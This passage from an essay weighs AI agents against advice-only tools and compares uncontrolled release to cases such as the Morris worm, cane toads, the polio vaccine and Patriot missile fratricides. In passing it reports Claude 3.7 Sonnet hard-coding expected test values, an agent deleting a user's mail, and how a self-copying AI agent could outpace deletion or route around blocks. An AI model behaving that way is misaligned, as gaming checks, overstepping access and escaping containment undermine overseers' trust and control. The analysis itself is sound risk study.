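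Gwern adds that a human reviewer can eventually do more harm than good, citing "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the human partners mainly picked among moves the computer suggested, and still contributed a good deal. By around 2007, on Gwern's account, human mistakes were increasingly deciding the games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. But chess suits this argument unusually well, because all the relevant information is on the board. The purchasing manager may know that a supplier's warehouse has just flooded, and the assistant cannot take that into account if nobody has put it in an email.

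Gwern also uses Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps, against him. People want excellent directions only because they want to get to their destination, preferably without driving.

### What a system gains by choosing for itself

Gwern's other argument is that a program needs less data to learn if it can choose the data itself, which would hold even if no customer were in a hurry. Suppose a laboratory wants to know an alloy's melting point to within one degree, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A program that always tests the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range each time, so it needs 10 tests. If it is instead given results from tests at random temperatures, it needs about 2,000 to narrow the range as far.

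Some skills hardly appear in data that a system did not help to collect. Gwern points out that a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, since a grip takes a long series of precise movements. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts to the result can learn to grip. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it better than any human. Programs that learned only from human games could also be helpless against a strategy so bad that no human in the records had tried it.

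This is good evidence that making choices helps a system learn, but Gwern defines agency broadly enough to include attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to some parts of a network's input than to others. Today's chatbots depend on attention, yet a chatbot without access to other software cannot cancel an order or move a file. The success of attention therefore doesn't show that a system has to act in the world to be clever.

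An adviser can also get much of the benefit of choosing its own experiments. The program in the laboratory could name the next temperature and leave a technician to run the test, which is how Bengio's Scientist AI would do research. It would still need only 10 tests. At an hour each, they would take the technician a little over a day's work, a delay few laboratories would mind. But no technician could keep up with a system that needs millions of trials, so this argument often depends on the previous one, that people are slow.

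A system that acts during training does not have to act when customers use it. AlphaGo played its practice games in simulation, where losing hurt nobody, and its owners could have sold it purely as an adviser to Go players. This approach is harder for work that nobody can simulate well, such as negotiating with suppliers.

### Whether an agent can always match a tool

Gwern offers a short proof that agents cannot be worse than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer. Where action doesn't help, it can behave like the tool and perform equally well, and where action does help, it can do better. In symbols, if the options of the tool are a subset of those of the agent, then

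best result among the agent's options ≥ best result among the tool's options

The inequality is true, but it assumes that each system makes the best choice available to it, which trained systems don't reliably do. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough future for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the losses. These are demanding conditions. Suppose an assistant that sends its own letters saves $1 on 99 letters out of 100 and loses $200 on the other one. Compared with an assistant that only drafts, it loses an average of $1.01 a letter. It would save money overall if it could tell which letter not to send. Summer Yue would have been better off if her agent had only suggested what to delete, which it had the option to do.

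The proof also assumes that giving a system more options changes nothing else, but other people may respond to what the system can do. A bank might let a read-only program look through every account but refuse the same access to a program that can move money. The agent would then have less information than the tool. An assurance that the agent would behave would not solve this, because the bank would have no way to verify it.

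Even when an agent matches a tool, it does so on the task its owner measures, and the comparison leaves out the harm to everyone else. The remaining argument for agents is about the long run. As agents get better at holding back when they shouldn't act, and as people trust them with more access, there are fewer reasons to prefer a tool. Gwern lists Drexler's 2019 report among the dissenting views, since Drexler expected specialised services to win commercially despite the benefits of agency.

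### From text predictor to agent

A language model on its own writes some text and stops. Developers turned it into an agent by adding four things, each useful enough to add for its own sake.

They first gave the model access to software by listing in its input the commands it may use, such as one that searches the manager's mail. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told an interviewer in May 2026 that the ability to generate text had brought with it the abilities to reason and to use external tools, according to a Milken Institute transcript (2026).

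Running a model in a loop makes the same model far more useful, because it can act on what each command returns. Suppose a model fixes a faulty program on its first attempt 60 per cent of the time. If it can run the tests, read the error message and try again, it will succeed within three attempts about 94 per cent of the time, provided each attempt has the same chance of success and the tests reliably detect failure.

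Developers give an agent memory so that it can handle longer jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and several hours of work produce more than that. The agent therefore saves notes in files and reads them later, so that on Thursday it can follow up on an order it queried on Monday. Bengio and colleagues left this kind of memory out of the Scientist AI.

A developer can add all three without retraining the model, and Auto-GPT had versions of them in 2023. It was unreliable, probably in part because its model had learned mainly by continuing text. People publish far more finished work than records of someone making many small decisions, running into errors and recovering from them.

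Developers dealt with this by using reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model attempts a complete job, perhaps in dozens of steps, and gets a reward only if the final result passes. In a simple version, training then changes the likelihood of every step in that attempt according to one number:

weight = reward for this attempt − average reward

Suppose the model tries to repair a program eight times and passes the tests twice. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the steps in the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in the six failures less likely, with a weight of −0.25. Nobody has to identify which steps mattered, because over many jobs useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, while the adjustments to irrelevant steps roughly cancel out.

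An attempt that passes its tests by a trick also counts as a success. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Anthropic's report that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes simply returned the values the tests expected. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training models to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, even if the engineers would prefer otherwise. The weighting rule supports part of that argument, because it rewards persistence whenever persistence gets the job done. However, this does not show that the model will persist at kinds of jobs it was not trained on.

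### YouTube's recommendations

The rule above is a simple form of REINFORCE, an algorithm YouTube was using for its recommendations by 2019. YouTube's earlier system predicted which video a viewer would watch next, while the new one also accounted for what the viewer did afterwards. Gwern describes the change as replacing a tool with an agent.

Suppose a viewer would click on a familiar kind of video 30 per cent of the time, watch it and leave. The same viewer would click on an unfamiliar kind only 20 per cent of the time, but would then watch four more like it. A system that predicts the next click recommends the familiar video, while a system rewarded for total viewing recommends the unfamiliar one, because that leads to an average of 1 video watched (0.2 × 5) instead of 0.3.

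In a talk that May, quoted by Gwern, the researcher who led the work called the change the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The researcher attributed this to the system's ability to "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending what they already knew. This was the company's own assessment, with success measured by what YouTube wanted to increase.

YouTube changed how it trained the recommender but gave it no new way to act. The recommender still displayed a list, and a person still chose what to watch, so outwardly it remained an advice-only system. But the new training changed the kind of advice that was rewarded. Gwern suspects something similar is true of Google Maps. Google presumably tests variations of the service on its users and keeps the ones that increase use, so Maps may be pursuing traffic and advertising revenue even though its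 engineers designed it only to show routes.

### Why companies might hold back

The longer a task is, the more a small error rate matters. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the job, it completes a 100-step job only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete nine jobs in ten, it has to get about 99.9 per cent of the steps right.

The calculation assumes that the agent never notices a mistake. If it finds and repairs nine errors out of ten, the 99-per-cent agent does as well as the 99.9-per-cent one. This helps explain why agents were adopted first in programming, where code can be tested by running it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through its public service. It also suggests that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine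 and finance, where checking an agent's work takes real effort.

Compounding errors can also make a human reviewer worth the delay. Suppose the 99-per-cent agent discovers a failure only at the end of a 100-step job, and then starts again. It takes an average of about 273 steps to finish the job. If a person checks its work after every 10 steps and sends back only the faulty batch, it takes about 111. Around 11 short reviews therefore save about 162 steps. Amdahl's law treats a reviewer only as a delay, which is misleading unless the machine is nearly always right.

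Liability also gives companies a reason to keep people in charge of expensive decisions, because they may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot promised. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and interrupt them. Developers sometimes hold back too. Znews' *Nvidia đưa máy tính lên không gian* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei called for tighter regulation in the United States and said Anthropic had delayed a new model.

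Anthropic, however, opposes requiring a person to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in avoiding that friction because it sells agents, but the programmer who tired of Claude Code's questions is an example of the problem it describes.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for restraint in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their view that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that businesses will choose to limit AI's autonomy because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They count audits, monitoring and narrow permissions as forms of control, so a person need not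 approve each action. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, reports that they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

Narayanan also thinks that adoption moves at the speed of people and organisations. In his slides, he notes that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, an estimate made before coding agents became widespread. He argues that AI has exhausted what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. Gwern also thinks that systems learn more by acting, but expects them to start doing so sooner. In an interview quoted by irvingwb (2025), Narayanan said that a system's power depends partly on the environment people put it in, and "that environment is something that we control".

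The two sides disagree more about error rates than about incentives. Gwern assumes a machine good enough that a reviewer mostly adds delay, while Narayanan and Kapoor assume one whose mistakes cost more than the review. Either can be right about a particular job, and which one is right can change when a better model comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives a company reason for restraint only while carelessness is expensive for the company itself, so a business has less reason to hold back when the people it harms cannot sue.

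### How far the change has gone

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

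These figures measure how difficult the work is, not how long a model runs without supervision. METR's tests involve no human help and no real consequences, and a 50 per cent success rate is far below what most employers would accept. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, one that completed five-hour tasks half the time would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about four minutes. Real failures are less regular, but the gap suggests why a company might still want a person to check the work.

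In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic examined how much autonomy people gave its programming agent, Claude Code, by measuring how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious projects. Anthropic concluded that the models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

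Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That could be true, but Anthropic notes that they may also have been attempting harder work. Stepping in works well when a programmer can restore code from a saved copy, but less well when the agent has deleted mail.

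On Anthropic's public service, which other companies use to build their own agents, about 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and it sometimes identified a human where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex, as we would expect from Gwern's argument, because approving every step takes the most time when there are many steps. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

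Newer figures show much heavier use. A later Anthropic report, based on about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, says the share of projects on GitHub (a site where programmers store and share code) with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. It also says Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. The software is also changing so that it needs less of their attention. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features that run agents in the background or on a schedule. In the most autonomous arrangement it describes, one program keeps handing out work from a queue and a person steps in only when something fails.

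Outside programming, the change has been slower. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40 per cent of respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent. Across all respondents, no more than 12 per cent reported scaling agents in any single function, such as IT or marketing. The figures are self-reported, and it is hard to tell from "scaling" how much the agents may do without approval.

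The spread of agents had not visibly changed profits either. Thirty-seven per cent of respondents credited AI with some effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, cites a June 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value and poor control of risks. Many large firms seem to be adopting agents because of what they expect agents to become. The growth at these firms would be hard to explain if companies adopted agents only when the returns were clear, as a simple reading of Gwern's economics suggests.

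### From "tool" to "worker"

The companies that sell AI have encouraged people to expect agents. In January 2025, less than two years after calling GPT-4 a tool, Sam Altman wrote in a post that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year (quoted in If Anyone Builds It).

Jensen Huang went further in a speech in Washington that October. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said, according to the transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025). He argued that Excel and Word are tools because people use them, whereas AI systems are workers that use tools. In a robotaxi, for example, the AI is the chauffeur and the car is its tool.

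Huang also explained why the distinction between tools and workers matters commercially. He valued the market for information technology tools at about a trillion dollars, and the world economy, where AI workers could be sold, at about a hundred trillion. A company that sells workers rather than tools can compete for what its customer spends on wages as well as software. Angelo (2026), in *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI’s future*, reports that by March 2026 Huang was imagining that Nvidia would have 75,000 human employees and 7.5 million agents in a decade.

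Huang was less bold when he addressed people who feared for their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that he reassured them that spring by describing agents and chatbots as instruments that help people do their work. He said that the purpose of a job and the tools used to do it are related but not the same. The second description makes the machine sound much more like a hammer than the first does, though both can be accurate, since an agent may do a whole task that is only part of a job.

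By December 2026 Nvidia was also promoting software to restrain agents. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) presents OpenShell, a program that runs agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that strictly limits what they can access.

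## Inventions that reproduced themselves

People have released a few inventions that copied themselves. Whether anyone could stop them depended more on how fast they multiplied than on whether they had an off-switch. A sandbox such as Nvidia's OpenShell confines a program on one machine but doesn't affect copies that are already elsewhere.

### The growth rule

Let R be the average number of successors that each copy leaves before it dies or someone removes it. A single copy then leaves R copies in the next generation and R² in the one after. In general,

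average number of copies in generation k = Rᵏ

If R is 2, the tenth generation has 1,024 copies and the twentieth has more than a million. If R stays below 1, the line dies out. With an R of 0.5, the whole line averages only two copies, including the original (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Small errors in R matter a great deal when R is close to 1. After 50 generations, an R of 1.1 gives an average of about 117 copies, while an R of 0.9 gives about 0.005.

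R depends on the surroundings as well as the design. It falls when copies run out of food or room, and people can lower it by removing copies. If they remove a fraction c of the copies before these reproduce, R drops to R(1 − c). They can therefore eliminate the copies only by removing a fraction greater than 1 − 1/R, which is half if R is 2 and nine-tenths if R is 10.

A car company can stop production by closing its assembly line, because cars don't build more cars. The maker of something that copies itself controls only the design and the first release.

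### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer across a network. He wanted to show how weak network security was. He intended the worm to reach many machines but use so little of their time that it would inconvenience nobody.

Morris had foreseen that copies might pile up on one machine, so he had the worm check each computer for an existing copy and stay out if there was one. But an operator could have kept the worm away by making a clean computer report that it already had a copy, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He assumed this would produce few extra copies, and that operators would clear those whenever they shut a machine down.

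The exception let about one in seven attempts to spread succeed on a machine that already had a copy, which removed the limit that would have kept copies from far outnumbering computers. On a network where every machine already has a copy, one that makes seven attempts before someone shuts it down will leave one successor on average, just enough to keep the numbers steady. One that makes 70 attempts will leave ten. Morris's guess at the number of attempts was far too low. Computers slowed to a standstill, and restarting them helped only for a few minutes before the worm came back.

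Morris worked largely in secret, so no expert checked his figures. But a warning had been in print since 1982, when John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, described their experiments with worms that did useful work on idle computers. One night a worm malfunctioned, and in the morning they found crashed machines all over the building. They stopped every copy by sending a special message they had prepared. Morris had no equivalent, so when he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late to help.

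Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm reached. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, writes only that it infected thousands, on a network of more than 60,000. The usual figure is 6,000. Paul Graham, a friend of the worm's author, Robert Morris, later wrote that he was there when people came up with that figure by guessing that the network had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected a tenth of them.

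A history published by the IETF, which develops Internet standards, records that most computers were free of the worm within 48 to 72 hours, mainly thanks to staff at university research centres. They closed the security holes it used, so cleaned machines could not be reinfected, and R, the average number of machines each infected machine went on to infect, fell below 1. The same history describes a dispute over whether the worm had escaped by accident during testing. The courts convicted Morris because he had meant to get into computers without permission, so they did not need to decide whether he had meant to do damage.

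### The cane toad

Sugar growers in Queensland were losing crops to native beetles whose grubs eat cane roots. After experiments with chemicals, entomologists decided to import the cane toad, a large species from Central and South America that growers in Puerto Rico and Hawaii had already tried against beetles.

The entomologists who introduced cane toads to Australia assumed that the toads would eat the pest beetles and do no harm. A proposal quoted by the State Library of Queensland argued that there was "no evidence to show that its presence here would prove harmful in any way". Such evidence was lacking mainly because nobody had looked for it. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Cane toads introduced*, the entomologists had not tested whether the toads were likely to eat the beetles, or studied how the toads might affect the Australian environment.

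Walter Froggatt, a retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, warned that the toad was "immune from enemies, omnivorous in its habits, and breeding all the year round". Each trait is a reason to expect a high R. He thought the toad might become as great a pest as the rabbit, and persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. The growers protested, and releases resumed in 1936. The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia* reports that he was the only opponent to speak out, and that eminent scientists accused him of "an incurable bias".

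PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* says that Reg Mungomery, a government entomologist, caught 102 cane toads in Hawaii, and that 101 of them reached Queensland alive on 22 June 1935. He bred them in an enclosure and released 2,400 toads on 19 August, a 24-fold increase in 58 days. Growth was far slower in the wild, where toads take time to mature and most die young. But a female can lay thousands of eggs at a time. If she lays 10,000 in her life, only two need to survive and breed to keep the population steady, so it may still grow even if predators kill 99 per cent of her young.

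The toads did little to control the beetles. Adult beetles spend much of their time up in the plants and the grubs live underground, so toads seldom meet either. Many lizards, snakes and quolls (cat-sized marsupial carnivores) die from the toads' poison when they try to eat them. The toads have since spread southwards and across the north-west, and the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* says that predators have been unable to control them. People can clear toads from a pond or fence off a water source, but nobody has found a way to remove the species from the continent.

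The toads also changed as they spread. In 2006 the biologists Ben Phillips, Richard Shine and colleagues reported that the first toads to arrive at a new site had longer legs than those that came later, and that the invasion had sped up over the decades. The fastest toads met and bred at the front. Mungomery had chosen the toad for its appetite, but once it was loose, the toads that were best at spreading and surviving left the most descendants.

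### The moth that ate the prickly pear

Experts trusted the toad partly because an earlier import had worked. Prickly pear, a cactus settlers had brought from the Americas, had overrun tens of millions of acres of farmland in eastern Australia. In 1926 entomologists began releasing *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentinian moth whose caterpillars eat the plant from the inside. They wanted something that would spread by itself over land too vast to clear by hand. By the early 1930s the caterpillars had destroyed most of the infestation, and farmers returned. The Conversation notes that this success strengthened the consensus that biological control was also the answer for sugar cane.

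Like the toad, the moth could not be recalled once it was released. It was safe because its caterpillars lived only on cacti, and Australia has no native cacti. The entomologists had checked this by offering the caterpillars a range of other plants, including crops. Once the caterpillars had eaten most of the prickly pear, the moths could no longer replace themselves, and their numbers fell until there were only enough to keep the cactus in check. The toad could eat almost anything, so its numbers would not have fallen much even if it had cleared out the beetles.

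Most species that people have released against pests have not become pests themselves, and the toad is a notorious exception. But even the moth has become a pest in some places. South Africa imported it from Australia in the 1930s, and in 1957 people took it from South Africa to the Caribbean island of Nevis to control prickly pear on grazing land. By 1989 it had reached Florida, perhaps in a shipment of ornamental plants. It now attacks native cacti, some of them very rare, along the coasts of the south-eastern United States, and it threatens Mexico, where prickly pear is an important food crop. Mexico wiped it out on two small islands after catching it early.

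The moth still ate only cacti, a diet that was harmless in Australia but destructive in a region with many native cacti. The Australian tests were sound, but they assessed the risk only for Australia, and the people who chose the moth could not control where its descendants went thirty years later.

### The oral polio vaccine

The oral polio vaccine has done far more good than the other inventions described here. It contains live polioviruses that Albert Sabin weakened in the 1950s so that they would rarely cause disease. They multiply in a child's gut, which produces immunity, and can then pass to other people. Health workers considered this spread an advantage because it protected some children they had not reached. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) reports that the vaccine has helped reduce paralytic polio by more than 99.9 per cent since 1988.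 TV360 Nigeria cites an estimate that polio vaccines have prevented 20 million cases of paralysis.

The oral polio vaccine's safety depends on its virus staying weak, but the virus changes as it copies itself. After some weeks in one person, or a longer time in a community, it can lose the mutations that weakened it and regain its ability to attack nerves. This used to paralyse about 200 to 400 vaccine recipients and close contacts a year. The virus can also start an outbreak in places where few children are immune. In well-vaccinated places, each infection causes fewer than one other on average, so the virus dies out. Researchers can estimate how long a virus has been spreading by counting the changes in one stretch of its genes. That stretch gains about ten changes a year, so a virus with 40 has probably been spreading for about four years.

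#### The withdrawal of type 2

The vaccine contained all three types of poliovirus. Nobody had found wild type 2 since 1999, yet *OPV Cessation*, from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (a partnership that includes the World Health Organization), says that the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing more than 90 per cent of cases from circulating vaccine-derived virus. Continuing to use that part seemed to do more harm than good, so 155 countries and territories switched to a vaccine with only types 1 and 3 within two weeks in April 2016.

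The planners knew that children born after the switch would have no immunity to type 2 infection in the gut, so R would rise every year and any virus still spreading had to be stopped quickly. WHO (2015) made the date conditional on at least six months without a persistent outbreak of vaccine-derived type 2. Every country that used the oral vaccine was also supposed to introduce at least one dose of an injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and cannot revert. Some outsiders were more pessimistic. In 2007 the virologist Konstantin Chumakov and three colleagues had argued that the world should keep vaccinating against polio even after eradicating the wild virus.

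The planners expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that, and stockpiled 519 million doses of type 2 vaccine to fight them. They went ahead after securing only about half of the injected vaccine they needed. Researchers later found that the virus had already been spreading undetected in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines at the time.

For two years the plan seemed to be working. Roland Sutter of the World Health Organization wrote an early assessment titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*. But there were 84 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio in the third year, 544 in the fourth and more than 1,000 in the fifth. Sutter was one of the two experts who conducted the official evaluation in 2024, which concluded that "the switch was a failure". The draft (GPEI, 2024) had called it "an unqualified failure". By then the vaccine-derived virus had paralysed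 more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 in the about six years before the switch.

The forecast of how many outbreaks the old vaccine would start was quite accurate, but according to Molodecky and Sutter, the planners overestimated how well health workers would stop them. Campaigns often came too late and covered too small an area. The main tool against the outbreaks was also a live type 2 vaccine, which could start new ones. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26 separate vaccine-derived strains in eight years, and 22 of them came from vaccine used inside the country to fight type 2. But Pakistan and Syria stopped their early outbreaks with large, repeated campaigns. In Egypt, where more than 95 per cent of children receive their routine vaccines, the virus turned up in sewage for about two years without paralysing any children.

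Recalling the vaccine could not remove the virus that had come from it. Countries also could not easily reverse the decision, because manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk and the strict rules for containing the virus made it hard to restart production.

#### The newer vaccine and the current numbers

Since 2021 health workers have had a new type 2 polio vaccine designed to be more genetically stable. TV360 Nigeria reports that more than two billion doses have been used. The vaccine is an improvement, but it can still revert to a harmful form. By May 2024 it had started at least 15 outbreaks, with 94 cases, a small share of the total since its introduction. Some countries had also delayed their campaigns to wait for it, which gave existing outbreaks more time to spread.

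Cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio are now falling. WHO (2026) lists 448 in 2024, 227 in 2025 and 65 in 2026 up to 28 July, though late reports will raise the last figure. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports 48 cases of wild polio in 2026 by late October, so the vaccine-derived virus still paralyses more children than the wild virus does.

Ake (2026), in *World Polio Day*, reports that independent assessors confirmed that year that type 2 polio outbreaks had ended in five African countries, including Uganda, but that further vaccination rounds in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding. A month later, GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) listed two samples of vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus from Kampala, Uganda's capital, both collected on 3 November. The virus may have arrived anew, but a country that has eliminated it can easily get it back while it is spreading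 nearby.

### Independence without intention

The worm and the virus had no desires, and the toad wanted at most food, yet all three escaped the control of the people who released them. So even if a machine has no will of its own, people may be unable to stop it. These cases also do not fit the claim that harm comes only from users, because after the first release there was often no user to blame. Morris's worm only followed his instructions, but he had not worked out what one of them, the one-in-seven rule, would cause.

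Part of this carries over to AI. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can quickly make an exact copy. A developer that publishes the file can no more recall every copy than Mungomery could recall his toads, although in this case people do the copying. The growth rule would also apply to an AI agent that copied itself to other computers, and how fast the computers' owners deleted the copies would matter as much as the agent's skill. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days. If the owners find and delete a copy after five days on average, R is about 0.5 and the copies soon die out. If they take 20 days, R is about 2 and the copies multiply.

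In other ways AI is much easier to control than a toad or a virus. A toad can live on whatever insects it finds, but the most capable models need expensive, specialised computers that their owners can switch off. Many models never leave the developer's own servers, so the developer can withdraw them quickly. Copying a model does not alter it, so it cannot revert to a more dangerous form unless someone retrains it, whereas the weakened virus in the polio vaccine can revert as it replicates. And when a program spreads by exploiting a security hole, engineers can send the repair over the same network, as they did with the Morris worm in 1988.

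But the comparison may also be too comforting, because none of these inventions could plan. The worm kept using the same few methods after operators had learned to block them, and toads do not search a fence for weak points. An agent that is good at getting around obstacles might look for another route when someone closed the first, so R could rise again after people had pushed it below 1.

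## Machines that acted faster than their operators

A machine can escape control without copying itself if it does its harm before anyone can stop it. When the harm builds up steadily,

damage = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a mail assistant starts deleting ten messages a minute by mistake. Its owner notices after 15 minutes, takes a minute to decide what to do and needs four more to reach the computer, so she loses 200 messages. A switch she could press the moment she made up her mind would have saved only 40 of them. If the assistant worked ten times as fast, she would lose 2,000 messages in the same 20 minutes.

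Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, defines a machine's damage potential in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) as the harm it could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and what kind of control people have. Instead of keeping a person in the loop, designers can put one "on the loop", so that the machine carries on unless the person intervenes. Scharre warns that this may offer little protection when the machine is much faster than the person. He writes that a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car on a busy highway "merely the illusion of control".

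Some harm comes all at once, as in a collision, and reacting a second too late may be no better than not reacting at all. Norbert Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine only after it has acted applies most directly to these cases.

### USS Tang

On the night of 24 October 1944, the American submarine Tang was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait and had two torpedoes left. The crew withdrew to a safe distance and spent about an hour checking them, inspecting the gyroscopes and seeing that the steering moved freely. According to the U.S. Navy's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a damage report written after the war, the first ran straight towards its target. The second curved sharply left and came back, hitting the submarine about 20 seconds after the crew fired it. Of the 87 men aboard, 78 died.

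The men on the bridge saw almost at once that the torpedo had turned, because its wake glowed in the dark. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear. But it had been moving at about six knots, and at that speed the 311-foot submarine needed about 31 seconds to travel its own length. The manoeuvre only made the torpedo strike further aft. The crew had noticed and decided quickly, but they could not steer or disarm the torpedo, and they could not move the submarine fast enough.

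The torpedo's one safeguard was that its warhead armed only after running about 200 yards, which took around 12 seconds. That would protect the submarine from an explosion just outside the tube, but a torpedo that circled back had time to arm. The Navy was still developing a device to prevent circular runs when it wrote the damage report.

The official loss account in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS-306)* calls the sinking "a stroke of singular misfortune". That is fair to the crew, who had checked the torpedo carefully. But the damage report says another submarine, Tullibee, had probably sunk itself the same way seven months earlier. The Navy could not have learned this from Tullibee's crew in time to help Tang, because the only survivor was in a Japanese prison camp.

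### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that uses radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorises the shot, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in lower airspace, where friend and enemy were much easier to confuse. Hawley writes that the original guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

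The Army changed how it operated Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War because short-range ballistic missiles left too little time for people to control each step. Hawley thinks Patriot's apparent success then made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the problems that automation could cause in air defence, but he failed to persuade the people developing the system and its training.

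#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, so they also matched a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft also did not answer Patriot's automatic signal checking whether it was friendly.

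The computer classified the Tornado, but the Patriot crew launched the missile. They had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on general threats and paid little attention to false alarms or the weapons Iraq was likely to use.

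They also had little information to check the computer against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. The Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, and its crew had no warning of it. The inquiry uses "autonomously" to mean that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

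#### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders kept Patriot units in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Hawley says they apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," to prepare for a possible attack. He either did not know or did not remember that the units were in automatic mode and would fire once their launchers were ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

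The standby rule was meant to give people more control, but it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The man who gave the order believed he could still decide whether to fire.

#### What the American inquiry found

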